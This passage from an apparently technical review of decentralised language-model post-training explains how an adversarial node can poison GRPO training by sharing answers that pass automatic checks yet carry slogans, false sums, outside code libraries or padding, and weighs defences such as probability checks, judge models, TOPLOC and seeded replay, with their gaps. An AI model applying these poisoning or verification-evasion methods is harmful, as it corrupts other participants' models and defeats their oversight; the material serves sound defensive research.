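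A simpler defence is never to rebuild the reference. Nodes could agree on one file at the start and compare its hash, which requires exact agreement only once. The algorithms in Jiang's separate analysis of distributed DPO share a single reference in this way. Jiang and colleagues also suggest SimPO and ORPO, which train on preference pairs without a reference. They warn that SimPO may be sensitive to differences in prompt length between clients, and that ORPO may overfit to each client's own data.

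### Who is responsible when there is no server?

Jiang and colleagues propose cryptographic logs to replace the records that a server would keep. In the ring, one node's log might reveal little. Nodes 2 and 3 never received a message from the adversary, but after ten rounds both had learned a preference against the safe answer. Every entry in their logs would carry the valid signature of an honest node. An investigator would also need the logs of nodes 1 and 4, and in a larger network those of every node along the path from the adversary. Gabrielli and Tolomei observed the same kind of spread with backdoors, which honest nodes picked up from their neighbours and passed on.

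One option is to hold each institution responsible for the model it uses. Gossip gives every node its own copy of the model, so a hospital could test its copy before its doctors rely on it. But the hospital can't inspect the comparisons that shaped the model, and it could be blamed for the actions of an attacker it has never dealt with, several steps away in the network.

Jiang and colleagues suggest another option, a small group of auditing nodes. To be useful, the auditors would have to see other participants' updates and be able to expel participants. They would then have much of a server operator's power, and the participants would have to agree on who appoints the auditors and who can overrule them.

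Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol needs no appointed arbiter, because every peer can repeat a disputed computation and reach the same verdict. A dispute about private preferences involves no computation that peers can repeat, so people have to decide whom to expel.

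## When participants share sample answers instead of updates

Nodes that exchange sample answers, as in the system that Amico and colleagues built at Gensyn, can read and score the answers they receive. But an adversarial node can put unwanted content into an answer that still scores highly, and the recipient's model then learns that content too.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Such systems usually train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2024. It collects several answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same question $x$, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward $r_i$. For a maths problem, the rule typically gives 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's *advantage* is the distance of its reward from the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

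$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Leaving out the limits that GRPO places on large changes, one training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is its token number $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The advantage carries no index $t$, so a good result makes every token of the answer more probable, and a bad result makes every token less probable.

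Suppose a group has four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If the first answer opens with an advertising slogan, the slogan gets the same credit of 1.73 as the calculation. The other answers don't contain the slogan, so their negative advantages don't penalise it. If the second answer is also correct, the advantages become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the slogan's credit falls to 1. If all four are correct, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

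Useful habits spread in the same way. Amico and colleagues at first rewarded correct formatting separately, then dropped that reward because the right format spread through the network almost immediately. Rewarding correct results still rewarded the format, since their checker could only recognise a correct result in the expected format. With eight small models, taking half of the training answers from other nodes raised the total reward by 94% compared with training alone. Taking three quarters raised it by 68% and made progress less stable. Amico and colleagues think good models were learning from the answers of worse ones, so sharing has a drawback even when every node is honest.

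### Poisoning through correct answers

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), from Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel, tested what a dishonest node can do with this mechanism. They trained four nodes on maths or coding problems, using Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. Each round had 32 questions with 12 answers each. One node was adversarial and supplied 25% of the answers. It shared answers that passed the automatic check but also contained something unwanted.

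These are the results over 100 rounds, averaged over five runs, with the effect of two defences that Blagoev and colleagues also tried:

| Unwanted behaviour | Effect on honest nodes' answers, no defence | With a probability check | With a judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% contained it within about 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Getting one simple sum wrong | About 90% success | Not stopped | Spread until about round 50, then faded |
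| Using an outsider's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped | Stopped |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The false sum also damaged the results the reward was supposed to protect. The honest models' accuracy dropped sharply on new questions that required that sum.

How few false answers are enough depends partly on who supplies the rest of the group. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a question contains a slogan and earns a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0. Each slogan answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so their combined push on the model is

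$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The push is 0.43 when the adversary supplies 25% of the answers and 0.22 when it supplies 5%, so cutting its share to a fifth only roughly halves the push. The push weakens as honest nodes improve. If 80% of the honest answers are correct, an adversary supplying 25% of the answers has a push of only 0.11. Consistent with this, most of the attacks took longer to succeed on models with 3 billion parameters, which were better at the tasks.

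The calculation assumes that all nodes answer the same questions, which Blagoev and colleagues call *horizontal* training. The inserted phrase failed to spread there when the adversarial share was very low. In *vertical* training, each node chooses its own questions and supplies every answer to them, so an adversary also controls the answers that its malicious ones are compared with. The false sum was tested in vertical training and lost little of its effect as the adversarial share fell.

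Several obvious remedies didn't work. Penalising the model for moving away from its reference policy barely slowed the spread of the inserted phrase and made honest training worse. Hiding the correct results from the nodes didn't help, because the attackers could usually work them out. Blagoev and colleagues also reject a filter for unusual rewards, modelled on robust aggregation, because most answers are wrong early in training. The filter would therefore treat the rare correct answers as outliers, although the model most needs to learn from them.

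### Checking probabilities and asking a judge

The probability check works when all nodes run the same model. In these experiments, an honest node picked each token from the model's 50 most probable next tokens. A recipient can therefore run a shared answer through its own copy of the model once and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50.

An irrelevant phrase fails this test, but a wrong digit may pass because several digits are plausible under the model after an equals sign. Long answers pass because the adversarial node used the trained model to write them. Blagoev and colleagues say their defences prevent everything except the long answers, but that overstates this test, which also failed to stop the false sum.

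If nodes run different models, a recipient would need a copy of every sender's model to make the check. It can't use its own model instead, because that model may assign a low probability to an honest answer from a different one.

The second defence works in both cases. A separate language model reads each answer and decides whether it is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If the judge rejects the answer, its reward becomes 0. Blagoev and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote out its criticism before deciding. They compared it with other judges on a fixed set of maths answers:

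| Judge | False sums accepted, % | Inserted phrases accepted, % | Honest answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.54 | 3.75 | 74.75 |
| 14 billion, without written criticism | 19.44 | 86 | 95 |
| 7 billion | 7.4 | 38 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.23 | 37 | 96 |

When the 14-billion-parameter judge wrote criticism, the share of honest answers it rejected rose from 5% to 25%, though Blagoev and colleagues describe the extra errors as slight. These honest answers were high-quality model solutions from the dataset. If a quarter of all answers contained the inserted phrase and these rates held, 44% of the answers the judge rejected would be honest. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes about honest answers but accepted more than a third of the answers with the inserted phrase, often because its criticism didn't mention the phrase.

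Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does more harm than losing it. In the group with two correct answers, both had an advantage of 1. If the judge rejects one of them, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the rejected answer's advantage falls to −0.58, so training makes that correct answer less likely. The same effect may explain how honest models unlearned the false sum, since the judge also gave a reward of 0 to their own answers that contained it.

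Using the model in training as its own judge failed. It received no reward for judging well and ended up accepting everything. Blagoev and colleagues left to future work the important test of attackers who try to get around a defence, for instance by adding text that persuades the judge to approve the answer.

### Who wrote the answer, and is it acceptable?

The two defences address different questions. The probability check looks for signs that the stated model didn't write an answer, while the judge assesses the content. An answer can pass either test and fail the other:

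| | Acceptable content | Unacceptable content |
|---|---|---|
| The stated model wrote it | A correct solution | A false sum that the model has already learned |
| Someone or something else wrote it | A good answer from a doctor | A solution with an inserted slogan |

A digital signature settles neither question, since it shows only which node sent the answer.

The company Prime Intellect had to establish where answers came from when it let outside volunteers contribute computing power to training a 32-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the volunteers' machines wrote the answers and a trusted cluster did the training. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 maths or coding questions. Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so most of the work could go to untrusted machines.

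To check that work, the company used the method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As a model writes, its last layer produces thousands of internal numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the volunteer's machine records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions, compressed into 258 bytes. A trusted validator feeds the finished answer through the stated model and compares the numbers. The validator can process the whole answer at once, so checking is much faster than writing the answer.

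Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the validator has to allow some mismatches. TOPLOC uses the 128 largest numbers because rounding affects them least, and its main test allows up to 38 of them to differ in rough size. In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different hardware or software produced at most 28 mismatches. Secretly changing the prompt produced at least 67, and using another model produced at least 125. They report 100% accuracy, but they set the limits after examining these kinds of errors, so accuracy could be lower under new conditions. They also expect small changes to the model or prompt to be much harder to detect.

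A more serious gap is that TOPLOC doesn't show that the model generated the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a dishonest provider could write any text, feed it through the correct model and submit the resulting numbers, and the validator would find a perfect match. A poisoned answer could pass in the same way.

INTELLECT-2 therefore added other checks. Validators looked for answers with many tokens to which the stated model assigned low probability, which would suggest that a model needing less computing power had written them. The system also assigned questions to each machine by a fixed formula, which prevents an adversary from choosing its questions, an advantage it has in vertical training. Machines that failed a check faced a penalty and expulsion. But a short slogan in an answer thousands of tokens long would hardly change the overall pattern of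 probabilities.

The volunteers' machines also ran the tests on the model's code. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that reported rewards fall within set limits, but a false reward of 1 would pass it. A trusted machine could detect the false reward by rerunning the tests.

### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter check on the words themselves. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the software adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by a temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

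$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

If the provider and the validator use the same starting number, or *seed*, for the random noise, both should pick the same token. Suppose the model scores the digit 4 at 6 and the digit 5 at 3, the temperature is 1, and the seed adds noise of 0.2 to the first score and 1.1 to the second. The totals are 6.2 and 4.1, so an honest provider must write 4. A top-50 check would accept either digit, but with the shared seed the validator can see that 5 falls short by 2.1.

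In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and mismatches usually left only two or three possible tokens. The method almost always detected a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter within 300 tokens. It also detected a simulated fault that chose 1% of the tokens regardless of the model's scores. On a larger model on mixed hardware, a simple average missed the mildest version of this fault, but statistics that emphasise rare, large gaps worked well. A poisoned answer may also contain only a few large gaps, so the choice of statistic would matter there too, although they didn't test poisoned answers.

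Requiring an exact match would be simpler, but it could reject many honest answers. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that varying how many requests were processed together changed 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens, depending on the model and task. At a rate of 0.4%, an honest 300-token answer would have about a 70% chance of differing somewhere. *MarginGate* and *LLM-42* (2026) both try to remove this variation. *LLM-42* does so by rechecking tokens in a fixed arrangement and rewriting any that don't match. Blagoev and colleagues expect that, with fully repeatable computation and a public seed, nodes could reject every answer that departs from the shared model's output, but they didn't build such a system. It would still accept a false sum from an honest model that had already learned it.

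### When the reward comes from human preferences

These poisoning and sharing experiments all scored answers with automatic checks rather than human preferences. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes such checks as a replacement for models of human preference. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that they are exact in maths and code, but in nearly all other areas the score comes from a substitute, such as a list of criteria or a learned judge.

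*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO with rule-based rewards essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because the training uses no outside preference labels. The paper excludes decentralised training, where an attacker can instead poison the answers that participants share. Using a learned reward model would bring preference labels back, so an adversary could attack through false comparisons, shared answers or both.

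A learned reward model might still make some attacks harder because it scores the whole answer, so it could penalise an irrelevant slogan that a check of the final number would miss. But it may also reward the wrong features. If false comparisons had taught it to favour length, for example, needlessly long answers would score higher, and the adversary wouldn't have to include a correct result to benefit.

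GRPO can also turn a tiny difference in score into a strong signal. If four answers score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same advantages. An adversary whose answer scores 0.01 above the honest ones would get as much credit as one whose answer was far better. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, an adversary can't outscore an honest correct answer.

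If each node scores shared answers with its own reward model, nodes can learn different preferences from the same text. An answer that warns against a vaccine might have a positive advantage at one node and a negative one at another. Neither node has to adopt the other's preference, but both could still learn a slogan from the shared answers if neither reward model penalises it.

Human raters would probably notice an irrelevant slogan, but they couldn't score answers fast enough. At one minute per answer, scoring the 4,096 answers in a single INTELLECT-2 round would take 68 hours. Raters could check a sample, or train a reward model to score the rest. People could also write answers themselves, which Amico and colleagues say is possible in principle. Checking that the stated model wrote each answer would then be counterproductive, because the check would reject a doctor's answer for differing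 from what the model would have written.

When people disagree about what makes a good answer, a judging model's verdicts depend partly on who wrote its instructions, just as the updates a server accepts depend on the choice of anchor clients. Lowering the rewards for answers the judge rejected would then train every node to avoid them.

For learned reward models, nodes could at least check where a score came from. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, attach a cryptographic proof that a specific reward model produced the score, without revealing the model's weights. They tested reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Creating a proof took between 50 and 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. At that speed, one prover would need between 57 and 234 hours for 4,096 answers, so a training network could only spot-check scores. The proofs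 also require converting the models to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted models agreed with the originals on only 93.5% to 99% of comparisons.

Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that the reward model is unbiased or aligned, and the proofs for its scores would be valid even if it had been trained on false comparisons.
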